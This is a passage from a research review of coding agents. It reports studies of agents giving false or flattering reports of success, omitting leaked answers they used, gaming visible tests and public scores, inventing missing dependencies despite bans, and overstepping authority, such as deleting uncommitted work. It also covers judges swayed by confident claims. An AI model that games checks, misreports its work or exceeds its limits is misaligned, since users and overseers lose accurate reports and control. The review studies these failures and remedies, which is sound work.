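Borg and colleagues timed individual developers making a single change, while He and colleagues measured whole projects. If AI lets a team write far more code of ordinary quality, the project's total complexity rises even though each feature is as easy to extend as before. The team then has more code to search and test, which is extra work that a developer extending a single feature might never encounter.

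Code debt can also stay hidden until a particular change exposes it. Suppose that one in ten follow-on tasks runs into a rule written in two places, as in Patch B, and therefore takes twice as long. The average time per task rises by 10 percent. An experiment that gives everyone the same task will miss this cost unless that task involves the duplicated rule. CodeThread deliberately had agents build on the code they had inherited, which may be one reason it found a penalty.

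The lack of extra reversions is compatible with both results. Developers revert a change when its damage is obvious enough to trace and undoing the change is easier than fixing it. A gradual increase in complexity can rarely be traced to a single change. But increased complexity doesn't show that anyone later lost time, and it was a weak predictor of agents' later failures in the benchmark experiments.

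### What approval can detect

Besides faults that show up during the session, a knowledgeable reviewer with enough time can catch awkward code and breaches of a project's conventions. METR's maintainers rejected working patches for these reasons. How informative an approval is therefore depends heavily on who gave it and how carefully they looked, and a training signal that counts every acceptance equally discards that difference.

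Even a careful reviewer can't reliably detect extra work that depends on what the project will need next. A reviewer might spot the repeated discount in Patch B, but it matters only if the shop ever changes its prices. Other problems emerge only as many changes accumulate, each of which looked acceptable. None of these field studies links a developer's verdict on a particular change to the later effort of maintaining that code, so they don't show how often developers accept code that is hard to maintain or reject code that would have been easy to maintain.

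## How accurate are agents' reports on their own work?

A developer who accepts code without reading much of it relies on the agent's report of its work. Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports from real sessions against the agents' own records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.24 percent).

The researchers drew 500 random sessions from SWE-chat and took at most one report from each. One researcher compared each report with the conversation and tool outputs that came before it, and another verified the labels. A claim counted as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it asserted more than they established. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful.

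Reports averaged about six checkable claims. Of the 162 reports with at least one unfaithful claim, 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. The researchers' published accuracy figures for their automatic detector imply that about a fifth of all the claims were unfaithful.

Trivial errors, such as a miscounted list, also count as much toward the 37.24 percent as serious ones, such as a false statement that a fix is running in production. The figure could be too low even for this sample, because the researchers left claims unresolved when the records were missing.

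### What the false claims are about

To build a taxonomy, Yang and colleagues used cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then conceded that it was wrong or unsupported. They sorted 339 such claims:

| What the agent misreported | Claims | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far the task had succeeded | 235 | 69.3% | "Done", after pushing a merge to the wrong repository |
| An observation | 45 | 13.3% | 14 pending to-do items, when the folder held 10 |
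| A technical cause or rule | 42 | 12.4% | One audio component causes the silence, though no test had isolated it |
| What the evidence applied to | 28 | 8.3% | "Deployed and healthy", from a health check of the previous version |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some claims fit two categories.

In 110 of the overstatements of success, the agent claimed that work was complete when a required part was missing. One agent updated a form and reported that all changes were in place, but the same page had separate editing controls that the agent hadn't updated. In another 71, the agent promised behaviour that the code didn't deliver under some condition. One agent raised a search limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again, but the interface kept requesting 100 results.

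In the remaining 56, the agent treated an intermediate step as proof of the final result. In the failed database repair described earlier, for example, the agent reported that its change "ensures tables exist" when it had established only that the code now called the routine meant to create them.

The agents had done much of the work they described in these reports. In the wrong-repository case, the agent merged the changes and passed 225 tests, but it pushed the result to the project's main repository instead of the contributor's copy. A user who checked only the tests would have missed the false claim about where the changes were pushed.

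Overstated success may make up less than 69.3 percent of all false claims, because the taxonomy includes only claims that users challenged. Users are likely to notice a feature that doesn't work, whereas a wrong explanation of why something broke can go unchallenged.

### What happens after a user objects

Yang and colleagues traced 286 cases from the false report to the last action that dealt with it. On average, users sent 4.3 further messages, and the agent's responses and commands took 12.7 minutes. The medians were 3 messages and 5.6 minutes, but a tenth of cases took more than 32 minutes.

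These totals leave out the time users spent reading and retesting, but they include work the task needed anyway. In the wrong-repository case, an accurate report would have spared the user from having to discover the mistake, but the agent would still have had to push the merge to the right repository. The extra work caused by a false claim could therefore be more or less than the recorded totals.

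Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40 percent of their messages in these cases, compared with 18 percent in a sample from other sessions. Excluding the first objections, the figure was still 31 percent. Some of that dissatisfaction was probably about the broken software, which would have irritated users even if the agent had described it accurately.

### Why the two studies' percentages differ

Tang and colleagues examined 16,118 breakdowns that users had objected to and found inaccurate self-reporting in 22.58 percent of them. This doesn't conflict with the 37.24 percent from Yang and colleagues, who measured the share of all the reports they studied that contained a false claim, whether or not the user noticed.

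Both percentages could describe the same sessions. Suppose 37 of 100 reports contain a false claim and users object to only 5 of those 37. If users also raise 17 objections to other problems, false reports make up 5 of 22 objections, or about 23 percent.

The trend also depends on the denominator. Between February 2025 and April 2026, self-reporting problems grew as a share of all breakdowns, while breakdowns per user message fell. For example, if breakdowns fell from 100 to 60 per 1,000 messages and self-reporting problems fell from 20 to 15, the share of self-reporting problems would rise from 20 to 25 percent even though users encountered fewer of them.

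Part of the real trend may come from a change in which tools people used. Tang and colleagues studied agents in code editors and agents run from the command line, with the command-line sessions mostly in the later months. Self-reporting problems made up 27 percent of breakdowns on the command line and 20 percent in editors. But breakdowns of all kinds were much rarer on the command line, at 0.051 per user message compared with 0.132 in editors. Multiplying these figures gives roughly 1.4 objections to a false report per 100 user messages on the command line and 2.7 in editors.

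A shift towards the command line would therefore raise the share of self-reporting problems and lower the overall breakdown rate even if the agents' behaviour stayed the same. When Tang and colleagues analysed each type of tool separately, the share rose for both, but neither rise was statistically significant. The data are weak evidence that agents have become more likely to misreport their work.

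### Newer models in laboratory tests

In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a document describing tests of the models, Anthropic reports a test of whether models mention failures that are plainly visible in their records. The model receives the transcript of a coding session with a problem such as failing tests, a missing feature or a design decision that nobody approved. A user then asks for a status report or a description of the change. Some requests are neutral, and others begin with praise such as "Looks like you did a great job!" A summary counts as dishonest if it omits the failure.

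Models before Opus 4.8 gave dishonest summaries more than half the time. Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Opus 4.8 but much better than the older models. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, quotes the rates in Anthropic's card as 65.2 percent for Sonnet 4.6, 3.7 percent for Opus 4.8 and 4.6 percent for Fable 5. These rates fit Anthropic's description.

This is a large improvement, but the percentages don't apply to everyday work. Anthropic chose sessions in which the original model had misled the user, because other models seemed more likely to do the same in those sessions. This selection may also make newer models look better, because the sessions came from earlier training runs and older models may be more inclined to continue them in the same misleading way.

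A later Anthropic card, for Mythos 5.1, reports how often an automatic classifier flagged training episodes in which the model's final report contradicted what it had done. On tasks the models shared, the rate was 0.59 percent for Opus 4.6, 0.46 percent for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.18 percent for Mythos 5.1. The classifier flags only clear-cut contradictions, so it would miss many of the unsupported claims that Yang and colleagues counted. Sonnet 4.6's rate was 0.46 percent here and 65.2 percent on the summary test, so the rate depends heavily on the tasks and on what counts as misreporting.

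Progress has also been uneven. In one test, users asked models to run code or read a file without giving them a tool to do it. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 avoided inventing a result on 87 percent of these prompts, compared with 95 percent for Opus 4.8.

A milder form of misreporting appeared in a data-analysis test whose existing scripts contained errors. One script treated missing ages as zero. Opus 4.8 corrected the average and explained the change. Mythos 5 mentioned the zeros and their effect on the statistics, but called them a "convention" and kept them. A user could learn about the problem from either report, but might take it less seriously after reading Mythos 5's.

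Anthropic also asked models how to run a command-line tool they hadn't seen in training. When Mythos 5 had no way to look up the answer, it always admitted it didn't know. In another version of the test, the user quoted a subtly wrong example from a teammate, and the model had tools to check it. Opus 4.8 tended to read the documentation first, while Mythos 5 was more likely to run the example and correct itself afterwards.

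### Did the agent know better?

An agent may give a false report because it is mistaken, because it is confident without good grounds, or because its training rewarded favourable reports. These explanations overlap, since such rewards could make an agent overconfident or teach it to leave out a problem it has recognised.

Business software provides examples of the first two. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) had agents write code to manage orders, stock and staff leave for a fictional company. One task was to scrap circuit boards damaged by condensation. The agent assumed that wet boards must be in a fridge, searched for a location called "Fridge", found nothing and concluded someone had already discarded them. The boards were in the warehouse. This was a mistaken belief, and a report based on it would have matched the agent's self-assessment.

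Another task allowed purchases only from American suppliers. The company's records included each supplier's country, but the agent's code looked for words such as "American" or "Northern" in the supplier's name. The code ran without errors, but that didn't show it had picked the right suppliers.

In 20 scenarios, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents almost always reported success, whether or not they had succeeded. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that training on code had taught them to treat a program that runs as a completed task. But a program can run without an error message and still place an order with the wrong supplier. The explanation is plausible, though they didn't test it by changing the training. They also don't count how many reports were wrong.

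In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) counts false reports of success by older coding agents, built on models such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3. The agents worked with simulated email, shopping and payment apps and recorded either "success" or "fail" when they finished. Among 1,879 failed runs with a recorded verdict, the agents had recorded "success" in 1,425, or 75.8 percent. This percentage covers only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often a report of success is false. In the runs with false reports, the agents typically read a lot but changed no data, so they had little basis for claiming success.

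Agents may falsely claim success less often when the user can check the result. In simulated customer service with newer models, nearly half of the failures in airline and retail tasks ended in a false claim of success, compared with 3 percent of failures in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check whether the problem was fixed. Only one domain allowed such checks, so other differences between the tasks could explain the result.

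### When an agent talks itself out of a requirement

Sometimes an agent considers a choice that meets the requirement, commits to another that doesn't, and accepts that choice for a reason the task doesn't support. Wang and Zhang (2026) call this specification satisficing in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*. "Satisficing" is Herbert Simon's term for taking an option that is good enough.

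One task concerned a Python library that converts raw data into structured objects. Some fields could fail to convert, and the agent had to write a function that repaired those fields with new data while preserving the others. The agent first considered applying the new data only to the failed fields, which would have been correct. But a failed field with no new data would then have lost its original error message, which the agent wanted to keep. It decided instead to merge all the new data with the old, which could overwrite good fields. In its reasoning, it called this "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The code failed two of 69 tests.

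Just before agents wrote any code, the researchers asked them which requirements they had concluded they could handle differently from what the task stated. GPT-5.6-Luna described satisficing in 61 of 113 tasks, and DeepSeek V4 Flash did so in 105. Agents reinterpreted a requirement, assumed some situations would never arise, accepted a weaker version of the requirement, or decided that two requirements conflicted. GPT-5.6-Luna most often reinterpreted the requirement, while DeepSeek V4 Flash most often assumed a situation wouldn't arise.

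The counts probably overstate how often agents knowingly chose wrongly. They include cases where the agent was still undecided, and the question may have prompted agents to find deviations. The answers also did not predict failure. Without the intervention, GPT-5.6-Luna solved 47.1 percent of the 61 tasks and 40.9 percent of the other 52, so many of the deviations must have been harmless, or the agent dropped them before finishing.

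Satisficing makes it harder to distinguish misjudging work from misreporting it. An agent that has persuaded itself that a requirement allows its solution can report that it met every requirement. That report matches the agent's self-assessment but leaves out a doubt in its reasoning that the user would want to know about. Wang and Zhang didn't examine whether agents disclosed such doubts in their final reports.

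Anthropic found clearer cases of agents leaving out information they had. Its researchers gave models problems on internal company systems where the answers could leak, then examined the runs in which the model had seen a leaked answer. When asked about this in a follow-up message, the models acknowledged it in the vast majority of cases, so they could generally identify what had happened. But when the instructions described using leaked information as "cheating", every Claude model became less likely to mention it in its final explanation. Even when explicitly told to report leaks, Mythos 5 failed to do so in about a quarter of cases.

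If an agent admits a fault after a user challenges it, the admission is weaker evidence of what the agent knew when it wrote its report. In the database case, the agent found the fault only when it re-examined the code. Some agents may also concede a point just because the user pressed them.

### Does reward favour claims of success?

Tang and colleagues suggest that current rewards may favour working code and responses that announce completion, because honest self-reporting is harder to measure. They offer this as one explanation for the growing share of self-reporting problems. They had no access to the agents' training, and they couldn't identify a cause from the log for nearly half of the false reports.

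The hypothesis is more plausible if the people or models that assign rewards give credit for confident claims. Advani tested this with LLM judges, language models that read the record of an agent's run and assess whether the agent succeeded. Three judges' tendency to treat a run as completed was 0.27 to 0.36 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the run contained confident claims than when it contained admissions of failure.

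A judge can reasonably believe an agent that admits failure, so this gap alone doesn't prove a mistake. But the judges were also poor at telling true claims of success from false ones. Advani measured the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the best of the five judges scored 0.64. When Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style, about 20 to 25 percent of the verdicts changed.

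If judges like these assigned training rewards, an agent that had failed would usually get a higher reward by claiming success. The example of the two patches has the same incentive, because the quick patch got more approval when the agent didn't mention its defect. However, Advani's judges were older models, and most of the runs came from customer service. Yang and colleagues simply asked GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims in coding reports, and it caught about 60 percent of them when it could search the agents' records.

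Yang and colleagues also cite the Qwen-AgentWorld project, where a model that simulated the output of software tools learned during training to insert assurances of success. Its scores from a judge rose, but its accuracy did not improve. But persuasion doesn't work on every judge. In another experiment they cite, fixed persuasive answers with no information about the task won less than 1 percent of comparisons.

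Anthropic has more direct evidence that rewards shape how a coding agent presents its work. While a version of Mythos 5 was being trained, another model scored its conduct on some coding tasks. When researchers suppressed internal activity associated with being graded, the Mythos model became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls, draw attention to its own good conduct or say that it had followed the user's instructions. Its reward also fell. Its solutions changed little, and the researchers didn't test whether it made fewer false claims, so the result mainly concerns the style of its reports.

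In a transcript from the same card, the model found the reference solution in the project's history and matched its own work to it, which nothing in the task prohibited. Its final report presented a clean result and didn't mention the reference solution, which was a substantive omission. The model's visible reasoning mentioned that the task was graded, and a tool that translates internal activity into words produced text about needing to make the choice look like good engineering. Such tools can invent descriptions, so this evidence supports the reward explanation for that transcript but doesn't establish it.

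Training on rewards doesn't always make reports less accurate. Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5.1 both went through reinforcement learning, but on shared tasks Mythos 5.1 contradicted its own actions less than a third as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic's comparison doesn't isolate the cause, which could be better rewards, greater ability or another change in training.

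## Do agents keep to project rules when pressed for results?

A coding agent can write sound code, describe it accurately and still merge it before the assigned reviewer has looked at it. Evaluations therefore need to measure whether agents follow process rules separately from code quality and honest reporting. An agent may break a rule because a user keeps demanding more, because it can see a score, because the rule conflicts with something else the model favours, or because it fails to act on an instruction. A remedy for one cause often does little for another.

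### Broken rules that users complain about

Tang and colleagues found that the agent had violated an explicit constraint in 38.33 percent of the breakdowns that developers objected to, making this the most common kind of problem. The share was 49.49 percent in command-line sessions and 32.26 percent in code editors. But breakdowns of all kinds were rarer on the command line, so developers objected to a broken constraint roughly 2.5 times per 100 user messages there, compared with 4.3 times in editors.

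The share of breakdowns in which agents broke rules grew between February 2025 and April 2026. This rise was statistically significant in each of the two settings, unlike the rise in inaccurate self-reporting. But breakdowns became rarer overall, so agents may still have broken fewer rules.

Agents marked tasks as done before the developer had approved them, ignored a request to reuse an existing to-do list, and added checks on already valid data to a script the developer wanted kept minimal. Most breakdowns of any kind did no harm beyond wasted effort and lost trust. Only 11 of the 16,118 did damage that was hard to reverse, and in most of those the agent had crossed an explicit limit on its authority. One agent finalised a release without confirmation, and another rewrote a project's history and deleted uncommitted work.

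The language model that labelled the cases attributed 73.68 percent of the violations to the agent failing to follow an instruction it had clearly received. This label nearly restates the violation itself. It rules out an ambiguous request as the cause but leaves open whether training, a long session or something else made the agent ignore a clear one.

The count also leaves out violations that please the user, such as a skipped review, although these matter most for training on approval.

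### Rules that agents break for no gain

Agents often break rules even when nobody is pressing them and they have nothing to gain. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) tested a rule that required a particular comment directly below the first line of every Python function the agent added or changed. A session counted as compliant only if every such function had the comment. Claude Opus 5 complied in 64.2 to 78.0 percent of sessions, depending on which of four writing styles the rule used. Claude Sonnet 5's compliance varied more with the wording, from 17.3 to 71.6 percent.

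The same unevenness appears in real projects. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared 6,541 commits by agents with their projects' instruction files. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but they followed some consistently and others essentially never. This suggests that the problem lies more with particular kinds of instruction than with general carelessness. Session length may also matter. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,650 Claude Code sessions in which the odds of compliance fell as the agent wrote more functions, a result its author treated as exploratory.

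An experiment on pressure has to compare agents with and without it. A 30 percent violation rate under pressure is not evidence that pressure causes violations if the same agent breaks the rule 30 percent of the time without pressure.

### A user who keeps asking for a higher score

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) made that kind of comparison in *Chasing the Public Score*. They gave agents 34 machine-learning tasks, such as predicting house prices or recognising dog breeds. Each workspace contained training data and a public evaluation set with the correct answers, while a private evaluation set stayed hidden. A simulated user reported the latest public score and asked for a better one, for up to 30 rounds. The agent could raise the public score by improving the model or by using the public answers, which would not improve the private score.

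The researchers ran 13 agents three times on each task, 1,326 runs in all, and found shortcuts in 403 of them. Every task had at least one such run, and 12 of the 13 agents took at least one shortcut. GPT models took shortcuts in 61.0 percent of runs and Claude models in 27.3 percent. The language model that labelled the runs agreed with the majority of human annotators on 92 percent of a sample, and most of its errors were missed shortcuts, so 403 is more likely too low than too high.

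To test the effect of pressure, they changed the user's tone on three tasks with four agents, which gave 12 runs per setting:

| User's tone | Runs with a shortcut by round 5 | Average round of first shortcut | Relative performance on private data (1 = best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 25.0% | 19.67 | 0.92 |
| Brisk | 58.3% | 8.17 | 0.44 |
| Demanding | 75.0% | 4.08 | 0.33 |
| Abusive | 41.7% | 12.17 | 0.31 |

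Agents took shortcuts much sooner with the demanding user than with the friendly one, and did worse work. The results for the abusive user don't fit this pattern, but with only 12 runs in each row, the four-run difference between the last two rows could be chance. The difference between the friendly and demanding users is larger and more believable.

The agents were initially given no rule against using the public answers, so they were breaking only a convention of the field. When the researchers added a reminder that the answers belonged to a held-out test, the share of runs with a shortcut fell from 100 to 75 percent. When they forbade using the answers for training, tuning or prediction, it fell to 8.3 percent, or one run in 12, even though the user was just as demanding. In one run with this ban, Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed the shortcut, reread the instruction and dropped the idea. With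 only the reminder, Claude Opus 4.6 decided that it should not train on the answers, then copied them into its submission.

This result is encouraging for anyone who can name the shortcut in advance. It doesn't fully isolate the user's influence, because even the friendly user reported a score every round.

### Visible tests without a demanding user

*SpecBench* and *Building to the Test* remove the demanding user and leave the score. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests, each of which checks one feature. Hidden tests then check the same features in combination. The measure is a simple subtraction:

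gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

In a database task, the visible tests separately check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, while a hidden test combines all three in one query. One program passed 100 percent of the visible tests but 35 percent of the hidden ones. Each part worked on its own, but the parts did not share the information they needed to work together.

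Agents passed nearly all the visible tests in almost every case, so the visible score was little help in identifying which programs worked. The gap tended to be larger on bigger jobs. Its 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, although size predicted the gap only loosely. A newer benchmark, *AgentSWE* (2026), reports an even wider gap when coding agents build other agents. In runs that ended development with a score of 90 or more, the finished agents averaged 9.9 on held-out cases.

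Zhao and colleagues call any positive gap reward hacking because the specification already requires the features to work together. That seems too strong, since an honest agent without the skill to make them work together would also show a gap. When the researchers inspected programs by hand, they found few deliberate exploits and many features that failed to combine. Stronger models had smaller gaps, which is also consistent with a lack of skill. In *Chasing the Public Score*, by contrast, more capable agents took shortcuts more often (a rank correlation of 0.77). The two results are compatible if more capable agents are better at both building working systems and finding shortcuts.

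Deliberate exploits did occur, and one of them shows that a score can do harm even when it doesn't influence the agent's choices. During a run on the C compiler task, an agent wrote a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. Another version, which only reproduced memorised outputs, passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search program kept the second version because it ranked versions by visible score.

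*SpecBench* has no runs without visible tests, so it can't show whether seeing them changed how agents worked. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) make that comparison in *Building to the Test*. They asked GitHub's Copilot agent, running either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, to rebuild an interactive data table in a different web framework as a reusable library, a package of components that other programs can include. A suite of 222 tests checked the table's behaviour through a demonstration page. Some agents could run the suite and see which tests failed, but couldn't see the tests' code. The researchers then checked whether selection, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation ran from the library.

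| Access to the tests | Model | Tests passed, of 222 | Runs in which the library lacked a feature or its version went unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Claude Opus 4.7 | 165–189 | 0 of 3 |
| None | GPT-5.5 | 148–173 | 0 of 3 |
| Yes, described as an aid and not the goal | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222 | 0 of 3 |
| Yes, described as an aid and not the goal | GPT-5.5 | 161–222 | 2 of 3 |
| Yes, without that warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222 | 2 of 3 |
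| Yes, without that warning | GPT-5.5 | 221–222 | 3 of 3 |

In seven of the 12 runs with access, the agent put some of the tested behaviour in the demonstration page. The tests passed, but anyone who installed the library would have found those features missing or disconnected. One GPT-5.5 run produced no library, only a single file of 1,758 lines. The researchers confirmed this pattern by disabling the library's resizing code. All 29 resizing tests still passed in a GPT-5.5 run, while 12 of the 29 failed in a Claude run.

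The tests did help. Without access to them, every agent delivered a real library with dozens of missing behaviours. The one GPT-5.5 run that had access but never ran the suite had a similar result, a real library that passed 161 tests. But the agents that used the tests neglected what the tests didn't cover, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts for a worker whose employer measures only one task. All three Claude runs without access included the agent's own tests and the file needed to publish the library, while none of the six with access did.

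Eighteen runs on one task are enough to show that this happens, but not to estimate how often. The prompts with and without the warning also differed in other ways, so the warning may not be the reason Claude did better when it was included.

### Stopping once an easy check passes

An agent without a visible test has to choose its own, which may be too easy. In *Building to the Test*, the agents that couldn't see the tests wrote small tests of the library's internal logic and never tried the table in a browser. One agent considered a browser test but decided its existing tests were enough, and it passed 189 of the 222 tests it couldn't see.

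In *DeployBench*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave five models the code behind published research and a fresh computer, and asked them to set up everything needed to run it. Of 181 failed runs, 102 ended because the agent decided it had finished, and in 60 of those it reported success. Many of these agents had run a real check. GPT-5.3-Codex, for instance, installed the code for a method of adapting language models, tried it on a toy example and stopped. The published experiment needed another library, which the agent had never installed.

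Fu describes agents that stop early as guessing what a grader will check, and he links the habit to training. He cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a model went through reinforcement learning for capability, with no safety training. The longer it trained, the more it did what it expected its grader to reward, even against the user's intent. That supports a role for reward in general, but the work didn't measure early stopping. Fu also thinks the problem grows with model size. The *DeployBench* figures suggest the opposite. GPT-5.4-Mini, the weakest model, ended 42 of its 47 failed runs itself, compared with 5 of 27 for the much stronger DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A weak agent may stop early simply because it can't come up with a better check.

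### Rules that conflict with security or privacy

Agents break some rules because the rules go against the model's own leanings. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three small models a standing rule and then 12 coding requests in a row. In half the experiments, the code comments contained arguments against the rule. One rule told the agent to save time by relying on an earlier login check instead of repeating it before sensitive payments, while the comments contained arguments for more security. GPT-5 mini followed this rule at first but was breaking it in every run by the ninth request. When the rule required the extra check and the comments contained arguments for speed, GPT-5 mini followed the rule throughout.

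GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 similarly broke rules that favoured convenience over security or useful data over privacy. Grok Code Fast 1 did the opposite on privacy. When told to anonymise user records, it sometimes exported them in full after comments complained of lost accuracy, and told the user it had done so.

So an agent is less likely to break a rule when its training already favours what the rule protects. In these experiments that mostly meant security and privacy, and an agent that refuses to weaken a login check may well be protecting customers. But the agent can't tell whether a comment is true, so anyone able to edit the code could use a false comment to persuade it to break a legitimate rule. The researchers forced a choice between two options in every test and did not test rules about code review, scope or readability, so it is unknown how models rank those.

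### Matching the remedy to the cause

In *Chasing the Public Score*, a specific prohibition worked well against a demanding user, and a calmer user also got better results. Ordinary lapses call for clearer wording, a reminder late in a long session or an automatic check that doesn't rely on the agent's attention. A visible score is harder to deal with, because the agent may game it without breaking any written rule. GPT-5.5 wrote code to pass the tests despite being told that the task required a library and that the tests were not the goal. The more direct remedy is to measure what the user requested, for example by testing the library from a program the agent didn't write.

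In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) describes agents given a task they couldn't legitimately complete. They had to get a project's tests to pass, but the project needed a package they had no way to obtain. Without a rule against it, one system invented a substitute for the package in all 16 runs. When the prompt explicitly prohibited this, it still happened in 15 of 24 runs. Some agents quoted the rule, then reasoned that they were only "providing the missing dependency".

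Matter then built a simpler agent and tried remedies separately, with 16 runs for each of two models. A tool for reporting problems made no difference on its own. A direct prohibition, with an instruction to stop and explain, cut the number of inventions from 16 to 3 for Qwen3.5-Plus and to none for GPT-5.6 Luna. Qwen's other 13 runs continued until they hit the step limit. Once the agent could also file a report that ended the run, neither model invented anything. In an existing system whose prompt stressed passing the tests, 13 of 16 runs still passed illegitimately with the same remedy. That number fell to zero only when Matter replaced the prompt and removed a recurring reminder to pass the tests. The agents needed to know what was forbidden and have an acceptable way to fail, and the rest of the prompt could not conflict with either.

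### Obsolete rules, hurried users and other people's costs

Breaking a project rule does not always do harm. An instruction file may name a test command that the project has since replaced, and everyone is better off if the agent uses the new one. Following rules can also be expensive. Voria and colleagues cite an evaluation in which instruction files raised costs by about 20 percent, while developer-written files improved task success only slightly and model-written files slightly reduced it. Many users also want speed, and someone building a throwaway prototype can reasonably tell the agent to skip the tests, since they will bear the consequences.

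Many open-source projects have restricted AI contributions to protect volunteers, who still have to review the patches that agents produce so easily. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) tested four agents on 106 issues from 49 projects with such rules. Nobody told the agents about the rules, and they opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 runs, not counting files that load automatically. Where the project required disclosure, agents truthfully disclosed the use of AI in 17 to 40 percent of runs. They ran at least one required check in 4 to 92 percent of runs. No agent declined to contribute to a project that bans AI contributions.

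Agents' ignorance of the rules explains part of this. When reminded of a rule, they often added a step it required, but they rarely gave up a result it prohibited. Quoting the disclosure rule in the agent's instructions raised truthful disclosure from 37 to 77 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 40 to 76 percent for GPT-5.5. Quoting a ban left refusals at zero for three agents and at 10 percent for GPT-5.5. When a message named the violated ban and asked the agent to withdraw, at most 23 percent complied.

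This is what one would expect from models trained to deliver results, but the study did not vary training. The models may instead give the user's request priority over a file in the project. The agents also only prepared contributions in a sandbox, and a user could still decide not to submit one. If the user does submit it, they might get a fix, but the maintainers are left with a contribution they had asked not to review.

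A shop's developer can waive a rule that requires testing the invoice code if nobody else relies on that code. If an accounts team relies on it too, skipping the tests saves the developer ten minutes but may leave the team with hundreds of bills to correct. An agent can still help a developer in a hurry by making the change and stating in its work report that it didn't run the tests, so the accounts team has a chance to run them before the release. The developer might be just as satisfied with a report that left this out.

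## Which training signals could reward maintainable code and accurate reports?

Neither user approval nor a test-based reward gives an agent a reason to disclose skipped tests if the user is just as happy not being told. Several research groups have tried or proposed other rewards.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) sets three requirements for a training signal. It has to be practical to compute for every attempt, reflect what the user wants, and stay accurate when training pushes a model to score highly on it. Tests are practical to run on every attempt and fairly hard to fool, but they cover little of what users want. Language models acting as judges cover more but are easier to fool. Expert reviewers are accurate and hard to fool, but having them grade every attempt would cost too much.

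The proposals also differ in when the signal arrives and how closely the experiments resembled real agent work:

| What earns the reward | When the signal arrives | Where researchers tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Passing tests without static-analysis warnings | When the code is written | Single answers to short programming problems |
| Good style, communication and tool use | At the end of a simulated session | Multi-step coding agents |
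| The user's next message | After each of the agent's turns | Multi-step coding agents |
| The user's verdict after a simulated outcome | After the simulation | Advice on shopping, restaurants and courses |
| Matching the code the user finally kept | When the user moves on | Code completion |
| Success on the next task | After another agent run | CodeThread and SWE-Maintain, as a measurement only |
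| An overseer's forecast of a step's usefulness | After each step | Two-step tasks and a small grid game |
| A reviewer model's ranking of passing patches | After all attempts at a task | Multi-step coding agents |
| An accurate work report | At the end of the task | A mathematical model |

### Static analysis combined with tests

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, built REAL, which trains a model on a weighted average of two scores:

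reward = α × quality + (1 − α) × share of tests passed

Quality is 1 if an analysis program finds no problems and 0 if it finds any, and α sets how much quality counts. Code that doesn't run scores −1. To check maintainability, the researchers used MyPy, a static-analysis program for Python that reports faults such as missing type annotations (labels that mark a value as a number, text and so on). For security, they wrote a detector that checks, for example, whether a user's input can reach a database command without safeguards.

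They trained models of three sizes. These are the results for the largest, with 7 billion parameters, on general programming problems (APPS+) and database queries (SafeSQL):

| Reward | APPS+: passes tests | APPS+: no MyPy problems | APPS+: both | SafeSQL: passes tests | SafeSQL: no security flaw | SafeSQL: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% | 64.7% | 88.2% | 58.8% |
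| Tests only | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% | 87.1% | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| Quality only | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% | 63.5% | 100% | 63.5% |
| Both (REAL) | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% | 85.9% | 100% | 85.9% |

The "tests only" row is direct evidence that training on tests can damage a quality the tests don't measure. On SafeSQL, the share of programs without a security flaw fell from 88 to 6 percent, and it also fell sharply for the two smaller models. The models may have learned to paste the user's input straight into a query because it is a simple way to get the right answer. This damage isn't inevitable, since training on tests alone barely changed the share of programs with MyPy problems on APPS+.

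Rewarding quality alone fails in a different way. The smallest model's programs were 99.8 percent free of MyPy problems, but only 4.4 percent passed their tests. An early experiment in this project also produced the empty files mentioned earlier.

REAL's gains look less impressive when measured independently, because the same checker supplied both the reward and the quality scores. *Beyond Passing Tests* compared ten ways of improving code with a simple baseline, which generates several programs and keeps the one a formula ranks highest. With equal computing budgets, fine-tuning beat this baseline only on the issue counts of its own analysis program. In a wider comparison of 66 techniques, one clearly beat the baseline on its main target, which is about as many as chance would produce.

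MyPy also couldn't distinguish the shop's two patches, since both lack type annotations and both would pass once someone added them. An agent could game the check by giving every value the type `Any`, which switches off most of MyPy's checking. Adding a complexity score would probably help little, since complexity didn't predict later failures in CodeThread and agents can lower it by splitting functions.

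### Rewards for style and conduct

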